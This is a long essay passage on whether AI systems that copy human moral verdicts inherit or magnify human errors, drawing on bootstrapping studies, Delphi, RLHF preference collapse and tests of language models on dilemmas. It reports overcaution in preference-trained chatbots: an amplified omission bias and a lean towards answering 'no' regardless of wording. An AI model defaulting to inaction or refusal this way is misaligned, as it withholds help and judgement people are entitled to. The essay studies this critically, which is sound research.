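The arithmetic also works differently for yes-or-no verdicts, because a copy that always gives the majority's verdict exaggerates the doctors' tendencies. If the doctors decide some type of case correctly 60 per cent of the time, the copy decides it correctly every time, but if they are right only 40 per cent of the time, the copy is always wrong. In the second case, some patients who needed a bed got one because the doctors were inconsistent, and with the copy none of them would.

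All of this presupposes a standard of correctness, without which *b* has no meaning. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein themselves say that their error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgements, because error requires a true value. A relativist who takes the profession's shared norms as the standard could say that the forty doctors' average has almost no bias, so the copy is better than any of them, while a realist could say that all forty are 30 points out on elderly patients. The hospital might never be able to measure *b*, but it could measure the noise, σ, within a week by sending the same file to two doctors, or to one doctor twice, without settling any moral philosophy.

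### Models that outdid their judges

Psychologists have tested whether imitation removes noise for more than fifty years, using tasks that have right answers. In a method they call bootstrapping, they fit a formula to an expert's judgements, without using the right answers, and then use the formula in the expert's place.

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Using each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, every psychologist had rated the same 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula by finding the weights for the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then checked both the ratings and the formula against the patients' diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the person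 for 86 per cent of the psychologists. When he fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons.

The margin was small. Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation, on which 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, and the typical psychologist scored .28 against .31 for the typical formula. An equation from earlier work on judgement accounts for the difference:

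accuracy of the judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the formula = G·Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible set of weights would predict the diagnosis, and G is how closely the judge's formula agrees with the one using those weights. Rₛ measures how consistently the judge follows his own formula. C covers any correct insight he has that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

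Goldberg's averages were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The formula therefore scores .68 × .46, or .31. The judge's inconsistency reduces this to .24 for him, and his extra insight adds back about .05. (The sum is .29 rather than his actual average of .28 because the product of averages differs slightly from the average of the products.) Copying him therefore loses some real insight but gains slightly more by removing his inconsistency.

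Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The averaged ratings scored .35, well above the typical individual, and a formula fitted to them scored .33. Copying therefore did not improve accuracy once averaging had removed the noise, as expected from the arithmetic. A simple published formula based on actual diagnoses scored .44. Most of the gap between .33 and .44 presumably comes from weighting errors that the psychologists shared, which a copy keeps. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a simulation of them will also weigh it badly.

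Correlations don't reveal even the simplest kind of bias, a constant error. If every psychologist had rated every patient two steps too psychotic, the correlations would have been the same, and the fitted formulas would have reproduced the error exactly.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found in 1971 that bootstrapping also worked for graduate admissions. He studied 111 psychology students whom the University of Oregon had admitted between 1964 and 1967 and whom its teachers rated in 1969. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, his 1979 paper, presents this study alongside four others. It reports that the admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the teachers' later ratings, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated .25. The committee's figure is uncertain because a change of rating scale left only 23 students for that comparison.

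Dawes then asked whether the formulas did well because they captured the judges' wisdom. With a colleague, he generated 10,000 formulas per task with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each piece of information counted (higher test scores had to help an applicant, for instance). He also tried giving everything equal weight. The accuracy of each method was:

| Task | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
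|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Teachers' later ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by the experimenters | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The copies beat the judges in all five tasks, but models with random weights did about as well as the copies overall, and models with equal weights beat both every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which information matters and in which direction, but bad at combining it. So most of the improvement came from consistency, which a system can have without imitating anyone's verdicts.

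Later reviews covered many more tasks. Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) covered 259 task settings from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of .55 for judges and .64 for formulas fitted to them. The formulas' advantage was smaller where judges had more expertise or a chance to learn, and where they had to identify the relevant information themselves instead of being given a list. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) left out studies that gave judges feedback, because people rarely get it in real life. Formulas were more accurate than judges in 42 of its 52 tasks. The average gain was .07 overall, .12 for novices and .03 for experts.

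### How far this carries over to morality

Camerer's paper seems to contain an excellent argument for copying moral judgement. Since bootstrapping helps under almost any realistic conditions, he thinks people can apply it blindly where the right answer is missing or vague and be confident that it improves predictions. The hospital can't look up who deserved the last bed, so it might as well use its doctors' judgement with the noise removed.

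I think the argument works only if the judges already tend towards the right answer. When C is zero in the equation above, the formula's accuracy is the judge's accuracy divided by Rₛ. Because Rₛ is less than 1, dividing by it moves the accuracy further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. A judge with an accuracy of .24 produces a formula with an accuracy of .31, and a judge at −.24 produces one at −.31. Psychologists could assume accuracy was positive when judges were diagnosing patients or predicting grades, but much of what philosophers dispute is whether people's moral judgement on a given question is right more often than not. If a magistrate in a slaveholding society returned nearly every runaway but let a few go when he was in a good mood, a formula copying him would be crueller than he was, because it would leave out the effect of his moods.

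In most hospital decisions, human moral judgement is probably better than chance. Giving beds to patients who can benefit, for example, is surely closer to any plausible moral standard than assigning them at random. But a single average for moral judgement hides the cases where it is worse than chance, and those are likely to be cases where nearly everyone agrees, so nobody has a reason to check.

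In these studies, the tasks closest to moral judgement were those where the "right answer" was somebody's opinion, such as a physician's or teacher's rating. Kaufmann and Wittmann had only four of these. The average gain from copying was .03, with a confidence interval from −.19 to .25, so copying could have helped, made no difference or done harm. For tasks with an objective answer, the gain was .08, with an interval that excluded zero.

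Moral cases also rarely come as a set of 11 scores. Somebody has to decide what to score, and that decision may contain most of the moral judgement. For instance, a formula without a pain score can't take pain into account. In Dawes's studies, people had chosen the information and decided which way each piece should count before anyone fitted the weights.

One of his examples does involve values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they believed would be better at stopping someone from shooting back. Opponents thought the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harming bystanders.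 Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better and injured them less than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

Hammond and Adelman took the considerations from people but didn't use their overall verdicts on bullets as training data, which avoided a good deal of confused judgement. This worked partly because the old bullet was worse on both counts, so a better one existed however the two were weighted. Allocating the hospital's last bed is different, because whoever gets it, someone else goes without.

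### Delphi

The fullest attempt to copy everyday moral verdicts directly is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which Rini, of the Celestial and Organic views, co-authored. They compiled 1.7 million moral judgements on everyday situations from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They then took a language model with about 11 billion adjustable numbers, already trained on commonsense questions, and trained it to predict those judgements. A user types in a situation, and Delphi answers with a yes or no or a short phrase.

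Delphi could handle small changes of context that a list of rules could not. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It also judged that throwing a ball was fine, throwing a metal ball was dangerous, and throwing a meatball was rude.

On judgements from the collection that it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict web text and had little further training, so its score is weak evidence about today's assistants. The test measures how closely Delphi copies the crowd, so if the crowd shares a bias, an answer that reproduces it counts as correct.

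Jiang and colleagues acknowledged from the start that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases. The public demonstration received more than four million queries, many from people trying to catch it out, which wasn't hard. Soon after launch, users reported that it ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of participants in the United States and lists limited cultural awareness among its failings.

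Only some of these failures are inherited errors in the sense of the second premise. American crowd workers' assumptions about manners are ordinary bias, which averaging can't remove. The ranking by race and sex is harder to trace, because Delphi was trained on a great deal of web text before any moral labels, and the prejudice could have come from either. When Delphi changes its verdict because a user has added an irrelevant phrase, it may be making a mistake that no rater would make. A copy can thus add new errors to the ones it keeps, and the bias-and-noise sum for the people it copies doesn't include the new ones.

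Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project of building morality models, using Delphi as their case study. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi "descriptive", meaning that it predicts what people would judge and does not tell anyone what is right. But Talat and colleagues argue that when Delphi answers a question about an act with "it's wrong", that answer is a moral ruling for which nobody is accountable. In their view, pooling crowd workers' opinions doesn't make those opinions ethics, and Delphi reduces ethics to imitating the majority of those workers.

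Jiang and colleagues' main reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed building an account of ethics from the bottom up, out of people's moral judgements. He later added top-down constraints, so that a theory of justice could overrule a common belief, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the bottom-up half and say that both halves are needed. They also checked its verdicts against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and tried to fortify it against social biases. Their other reply is that AI systems were already making decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that systems with no moral training did worse.

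The practical reply seems right to me for modest uses of a descriptive model. If a program is going to write stories or filter hate speech anyway (Jiang and colleagues tried Delphi on both), it is better if it can predict that people will find a sentence vile. But that gives no reason to use Delphi to decide anything on which the crowd might be wrong.

The appeal to Rawls is weaker. His 1951 proposal started from the considered judgements of competent judges, who were reasonable, calm and informed about the case, and who had nothing to gain from the verdict. Rawls set these conditions to screen out error before anyone generalised from the judgements, and crowd workers giving quick reactions to one-line situations hardly meet them. The top-down checks are more promising, but a declaration of rights is a standard from outside the training labels, so anyone who uses it to correct Delphi concedes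 that copying alone was not enough.

Other researchers soon built Delphi into larger systems, using its verdicts to steer game-playing programs towards acceptable behaviour in text adventures and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Companies that build assistants instead handle morality mostly through preference training, which has no equivalent of Delphi's 1.7 million labels for testing how closely a model matches human judgement.

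### Which kind of copy current models are

That leaves it unclear what today's language models copy. The hospital could have copied what its doctors do, what they say is right, or how they reason and change their minds. A language model learns from text containing all three: accounts of people covering for their friends, sermons against it, and arguments about whether loyalty is a virtue.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tested the first two against each other. The study gave six models short stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The stories varied the crime (assault, fraud or burglary), its seriousness (four levels) and the culprit's relationship to the witness (stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative). With different wordings, this came to 1,296 prompts. Each story was paired with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether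 people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?"

The models judged reporting to be right more than 90 per cent of the time on average, and answered that they would report at a similar rate. They predicted that people would report only about half the time. All three figures rose with the seriousness of the crime and fell as the relationship between culprit and witness became closer, but closeness made a large difference only to the predictions about people. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend for breaking into a house and stealing the valuables, because a personal relationship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. Asked whether people do report in that situation, it answered no, citing loyalty and betrayal.

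So the models can describe the gap between what people do and what people approve of, and their stated decisions are closer to what people approve of. In the hospital example, they resemble a system that learned from the questionnaire more than one that learned from the files. This matters for the second premise because such a copy leaves out many of people's lapses from their own standards but keeps any errors in those standards. If people sometimes act more wisely than their principles recommend, the copy leaves that out too.

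I wouldn't put too much weight on the 90 per cent. In the main wording of the stories, the culprit is the *witness's* friend or relative, but the question is what "you" would do. A model that takes this literally has no tie to the culprit, so it has no reason of loyalty to stay silent. Even a person might happily report a stranger's brother. A model could therefore answer "I would report it" without rejecting loyalty as a reason for anyone else. This is close to the point about Rini's car, which doesn't acquire a parent's reasons by learning from parents' answers.

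The model's answer to "Do you report it?" is also only a statement about what it would do. People who answer questionnaires tend to predict that they will behave well, and their predictions can't be checked until they face the situation. The study did not test whether a model would report someone when given the chance.

The paper also does not establish that the models predicted people's behaviour correctly. Four annotators judged 80 of the stories, and their answers closely matched the models' predictions, but they were asked whether each crime *should* be reported, which is a poor check on a prediction of what people *do*. The paper is also inconsistent about its method, saying in one place that the researchers ran each prompt three times and in another that they ran it once. Finally, reporting a crime has an unusually clear official answer. A dilemma on which respectable opinion is divided,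 such as how much age should count in triage, might show a different pattern.

Preference training may explain the lean towards approved answers, since raters reward replies that sound right, and few would reward a model for saying it would keep quiet about a burglary. The researchers compared four versions of OLMo, an open model. In all four, the model's stated decisions were closer to its moral judgements than to its predictions of what people would do, though the size of the gap varied a lot. But every version had already had some further training, so the comparison can't show what that training changed.

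The third kind of copying went untested. Each model gave one answer to one question at a time, and no one pointed out to it that its prediction about people conflicted with its verdict on them. A thoughtful person who noticed that half of humanity would protect a brother might conclude that those people are wrong, or might wonder whether the duty to report has exceptions. To find out whether a model copies that kind of reasoning, researchers would have to point out the conflict, see whether the model revises anything, and check whether the revision depends on the reasons they gave or only on how hard they pushed.

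## When the copy's error is larger than the human one

A copy made by averaging people's judgements is about as biased as they are, but other copies are more biased. In the invented hospital, the doctors gave the last bed to the accompanied patient in six close cases out of ten, and the system did so in nine. The doctors' files account for six of those nine, and the other three come from how the engineers trained the system or turned its calculations into verdicts.

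### From a majority to unanimity

Suppose 70 per cent of doctors would admit a certain kind of patient and 30 per cent would not. A faithful copy would admit 70 such patients in every 100. But engineers usually score a system by how often its decision matches the recorded one. A system that admits 70 per cent of these patients at random matches with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while one that admits them all matches with probability 0.70. The scoring therefore rewards a system for turning a 70 to 30 split among doctors into 100 to 0.

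A system that has learned the correct proportions can still exaggerate them in its answers. A language model that gives "admit" a probability of 70 per cent will output it about 70 times in 100 if its operators let it sample from its probabilities, but every time if they set it to give its most probable answer.

In an early demonstration, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao and colleagues trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67 per cent of the training photographs of cooking, but the program labelled the cook as a woman in 84 per cent of the new ones. The figure was presumably below 100 per cent because many photographs show clearly who is cooking, and the program relied on the common answer only when the picture was unclear. Forcing the labels to stay near the training proportions removed more than 40 per cent of the amplification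 with almost no loss of accuracy.

A system that copies people's moral verdicts should behave similarly, following the details of a case when they settle it and giving the majority's verdict when people given the same details disagree.

### What preference training does to a split

In preference training, this can happen even if nobody tells the model to give the commonest answer. The training pushes the model towards answers with a high score *r*, and a penalty holds it near the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for the best compromise between the two:

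new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Developers choose β. A large β keeps the trained model close to the original, while with a small β the score dominates.

Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, A and B, and both the raters and the text the original model learned from favour A by 60 to 40. The formula that links scores to raters' choices then gives A a lead in score of the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405. The original model's odds on A are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by e^(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

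- At β = 1, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so the model gives A about 69 per cent of the time.
- At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86 to 1, and the model gives A about 99 per cent of the time.

At β = 1, the same majority in effect counts twice, once through the text and once through the raters. At β = 0.1, the raters in effect count ten times. A β of about 0.23 would take the hospital from six in ten close cases to nine in ten.

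Xiao and colleagues point out that this happens even when *r* represents the raters perfectly, so better data on what raters prefer would not prevent it. At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the original model favoured neither answer. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the minority answer practically disappears. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 split among raters makes the model give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, collapse can come from the original model instead. If that model favours A by 99 to 1 and the raters prefer B by 60 to 40, the trained model still gives A more than 98 per cent of the time at β = 1.

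Xiao and colleagues experimented with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared the probabilities the original model assigned to them. The relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the scores learned from raters implied much more even preferences. This is weaker evidence about moral opinions than it seems, because a model multiplies the probabilities of a response's successive pieces of text, which makes longer responses almost always less probable. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance.

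The formula also describes ideal training carried through to the end. Developers can get less sharpening by stopping early or by changing the penalty. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with one that rewards variety, and the measured distance between the models' preferences and those learned from raters fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. A 60 to 40 split therefore doesn't have to become 99 to 1, although a model that kept the split would also keep any error the 60 per cent were making.

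### Models and people on the same dilemmas

It takes direct tests, rather than arithmetic, to show whether the models people use make larger moral errors than people do. The fullest is by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They gave the same problems to people and to four models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models either to answer as a person would or to advise a person.

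In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans faced 22 problems. Nine were collective-action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, as with medically assisted suicide or exposing wrongdoing at work. On these 13, Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in the models than in people. The models usually endorsed inaction. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Greater strictness about rules therefore does not fully explain the difference.

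On the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but the figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* show that all of the extra altruism came from problems where the altruistic choice was to do nothing. It may therefore not be an improvement on human judgement. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that the worker hates but that helps many people, they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average.

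The second study, with 474 people and a plan registered in advance, repeated the omission result and found another bias. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no". The two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" so often means doing nothing, and an example from 404 Media helps to separate them. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who says "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" and "no" to "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" has contradicted himself about a single situation, so the word must be attracting him. Now suppose the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate. Someone who would stay on the call in the first situation and stay with the roommate in the second may be attracted to inaction. (Leaving a call halfway is ruder than missing the start, so part of that change could be reasonable.)

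A third study, also registered in advance, gave 491 people and the models everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the gap in the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues report in their preprint that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so GPT-4o may have been an exception at first.

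In the 13 moral dilemmas, people had an omission bias and the models amplified it. In the collective-action problems, people showed no preference for inaction, so the models' strong preference for it cannot be an amplified human bias. Whether omission bias is an error depends on whether acting and not acting differ morally, but answering "no" to both wordings of one question is inconsistent under any moral theory.

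### Where the larger bias came from

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one that Meta had trained further to work as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not.

If the text-only version had no omission bias, the chatbot can't have inherited its bias from human writing. The first half of the 60 to 40 example can't explain the bias either, because the original model had no majority to sharpen. The raters' half still could, because a mild preference for caution among raters would be enough. If the original model gives each answer half the time and raters prefer the cautious one by 60 to 40, then at β = 0.1 the odds of the cautious answer become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, so the model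 gives it about 98 per cent of the time.

Raters may have that taste for reasons largely unrelated to their own moral judgement. A woman who would leave the call to help her roommate might still prefer a chatbot that doesn't tell strangers what to do. Training then copies her judgement about how a chatbot should talk, and the chatbot applies it when asked about the roommate. According to the paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the preferences of lay people and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

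This changes the second premise of the argument against copying, which says that a system inherits the errors of the people it copies. The version of Llama closest to raw human writing didn't have omission bias, and neither did Centaur, which had learned from what people did in experiments. Omission bias had looked like a clear example of an inherited error because people have it and chatbots have more of it. If a hospital trained a system only to match its doctors' recorded decisions, that system would be more like Centaur than the chatbots. The hospital would therefore have less reason to expect this kind of exaggeration, though it would return if the system always gave the majority's verdict.

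The evidence comes from one family of models. A model trained only to predict text may answer questions more or less at random, and random answers show no bias in either direction. Centaur is better evidence because it was trained to make choices. Cheung and colleagues also compared finished versions of Llama, so their study cannot separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers and safety rules that companies use in the same process.

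### Driverless cars and the wording of the question

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four language models scenarios like those in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from the human pattern in places. The models' preferences also tended to be more uncompromising than people's. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended the test to 52 models. Proprietary models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to human preferences. However, newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

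That looks like majority sharpening, but comparing one model with a whole population can mislead. If 70 per cent of people would spare the larger group, most of that 70 per cent would probably give the same answer tomorrow. A model that gives that answer every time may be no more extreme than any one of them. The population looks moderate because its members disagree. But the population is the right comparison for a patient whose chances used to depend on which doctor was on shift.

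Oh and Demberg (2025) make a more damaging criticism in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that models' verdicts on who lives could shift when the labels on two options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased the results, and concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". A difference between models and people measured with one set of labels may therefore be weak evidence about their moral judgement.

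Identical wording makes a comparison between people and models fair only if it affects both in the same way. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered in earlier studies, and found that the models often avoided direct harm in cases where people were more willing to accept it. The paper includes supplementary tests for the order and labelling of options, which can sway models.

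Cheung and colleagues have a partial defence, because they varied the wording on purpose and counted sensitivity to it as one of the errors they found.

### What the newer tests found

Two studies from 2026 pursue the omission and yes-no biases in more models, but neither set out to compare the models with people.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote each dilemma in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who wants it left alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both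 times means letting things take their course in both versions, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

They chose 218 dilemmas from a larger pool by having a language model play a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, then keeping the cases where at least two of these characters firmly wanted opposite outcomes. Their results for eight models, as percentages of the dilemmas, were:

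| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. In all three families, the larger model had the lower rate of double "no". Someone answering by coin toss would say "no" twice in 25 per cent of cases and "yes" twice equally often, so the gap between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no", but it mostly erred in the opposite direction, by saying "yes" twice. The rates also depend on the choice of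 dilemmas. Across the eight models, double "no" averaged about 30 per cent on the chosen dilemmas and about 17 per cent on a random sample of the whole pool.

The design is flawed because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question will score as having omission bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral question with options A and B into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31 and 203 per cent, depending on the model.

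Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to think first. Letting a model reason before it answered, or asking it to state a general moral principle and then apply it, reduced the average rate of double "no". Asking it for a tentative answer and then the best case against that answer raised the rate. They suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, it uses the extra reasoning to justify that choice. The two prompts that helped also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the improvement was a shift from double "no" to double "yes".

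Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closer to replicating the yes-no result on current models. In 1.35 million trials, Huang gave twenty dilemmas, many from the same materials as Cheung and colleagues', to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different amounts of reasoning. A person who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" chooses the word "yes", affirms what the question proposed, and may also be choosing the option printed first. Huang separated these by swapping the order of the options, also asking "Do you oppose?", and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

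On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position on the page. Some of the data behind that estimate are missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost no bias on the ordinary test of asking the question both ways, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It leaned towards approving when asked if it approved and towards opposing when asked if it opposed. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length. Every configuration had at least one detectable bias, and neither the newest nor the largest models were reliably the least biased.

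The lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2024's models persists in some language models, has disappeared from others, and has reversed in a few, so it is not a fixed trait of language models.

Huang's last experiment let the models answer in their own words, while a second model recorded which course of action they had chosen. In 97.5 per cent of responses, two different recording models agreed that the model had chosen a side. Each model's choices also matched its own ratings of how acceptable each course was, with a typical correlation of .87. Despite the instability, then, most of these models judged each dilemma fairly consistently, and much of the error came from forcing those judgements into "yes" or "no". The yes-no bias is therefore a greater concern for a hospital that asks its system "Admit this patient: yes or no?" than for a patient who types out a long question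 and reads a long reply.

### Larger, smaller and new errors

Omission bias in moral dilemmas is the best-documented human moral error that models have exaggerated, though whether it is an error is disputable. The evidence that models show more of it than people do comes from models now about two years old, because tests of newer ones included no people for comparison. It takes less moral theory to show that people err when they judge strangers' competence and character from their faces, since a face is poor evidence of either. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, a 2026 study, found a larger effect in GPT-4o and other models than in people, at least for competence. The gap remained when the models rated faces from 1 to 9 instead of choosing between two, so the forced choice doesn't fully explain it. However, the instructions told the models to rely on their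 instincts when uncertain, which may have encouraged the error.

Some errors seem to pass into models without becoming much larger. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, possibly for different reasons.

Selfishness and partiality are the clearest cases of errors that shrink, at least in what models say. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. Most of the models strongly favoured impartial concern for everyone's welfare and rejected harming some people to help others. This combination matched neither ordinary people's answers nor the established moral theories. The support for impartiality should encourage Price and Vold, who worry about machines that learn to favour their own tribe. But a chatbot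 gives up nothing by endorsing impartiality, because it has no needs or family of its own to put first.

Sometimes a model's bias runs in a different direction from the human one. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving characteristics such as race and sex. They found biases in all nine, with the open models showing stronger preferences for marginalised groups. A system that exaggerated ordinary prejudice would have disfavoured those groups. A developer's attempt to correct prejudice could produce this pattern. Whether the result is a new error or a fair correction depends on the question posed in the dilemma and the moral standard used to judge the answer.

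Of the models' errors, attachments to a word, a label or a place on the page are the hardest to call human. People are also sensitive to wording, but the gap of 4.6 points among Cheung and colleagues' participants is much smaller than the models', and the models lean towards "no" while people usually tend to agree. If the hospital's system has such an attachment, it would still refuse some patients because of how the form asks the question, even if the hospital corrected every mistake its doctors have ever made.

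## What speed, memory, knowledge and numbers do to an error

An error can do more damage without getting any larger. Suppose the hospital's system copied its doctors perfectly, and its training added no extra omission bias and no bias towards answering "no". It would still decide faster than the doctors, retain everything, draw on more medical knowledge and run in sixty hospitals at once. These four advantages affect inherited errors in different ways, and some of them also remove errors, but the third premise of the argument against copying groups them together as if each made errors worse in the same way.

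### Speed

The number of wrong decisions that pile up before anyone steps in is

errors before correction = decisions per day × error rate × days to detection.

Suppose an official handles 20 applications a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong because he misreads a rule. If his manager notices after 250 days, he has made 20 × 0.05 × 250 = 250 wrong decisions. A computer system with the same error handles 20,000 applications a day. Its owners watch it closely and find the problem after 10 days, but by then it has made 20,000 × 0.05 × 10 = 10,000 wrong decisions. To limit the total to 250, they would have to find the problem within a quarter of a day.

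The comparison is unfair to the system, though, because handling 20,000 applications a day takes 1,000 officials. If they all misread the rule and nobody noticed for 250 days, they would make 250,000 wrong decisions, 25 times as many as the system. So speed adds errors mainly when it leads to more decisions. Ranking patients in a second won't bring the hospital more of them. But a bank that used to review its customers' credit limits once a year might start doing it every night, and a benefits office that checked one claim in fifty for fraud might check them all.

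Much also depends on how errors are discovered. Suppose an investigation starts once 250 people have been wronged. The fast system reaches that number in a quarter of a day but does no more harm than the slow official. If the error shows up only in a yearly audit or a five-year study of patients, the delay is fixed, so every extra decision per day adds to the harm.

Many moral errors take a long time to notice. A patient who is refused a bed can't tell that she would have got one if her sister had been with her, so she doesn't know she has reason to complain. When a whole society shares the mistaken value, as with slavery, people can take centuries to recognise the error.

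American health systems used a program to choose which patients should get extra help. Its error spread quickly and was detected slowly. The program had affected roughly 100 million people by the time the economist Mullainathan and three colleagues reported that it understated how sick black patients were. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) uses the case to argue that such errors are easier to deal with than human ones, an argument discussed in full below.

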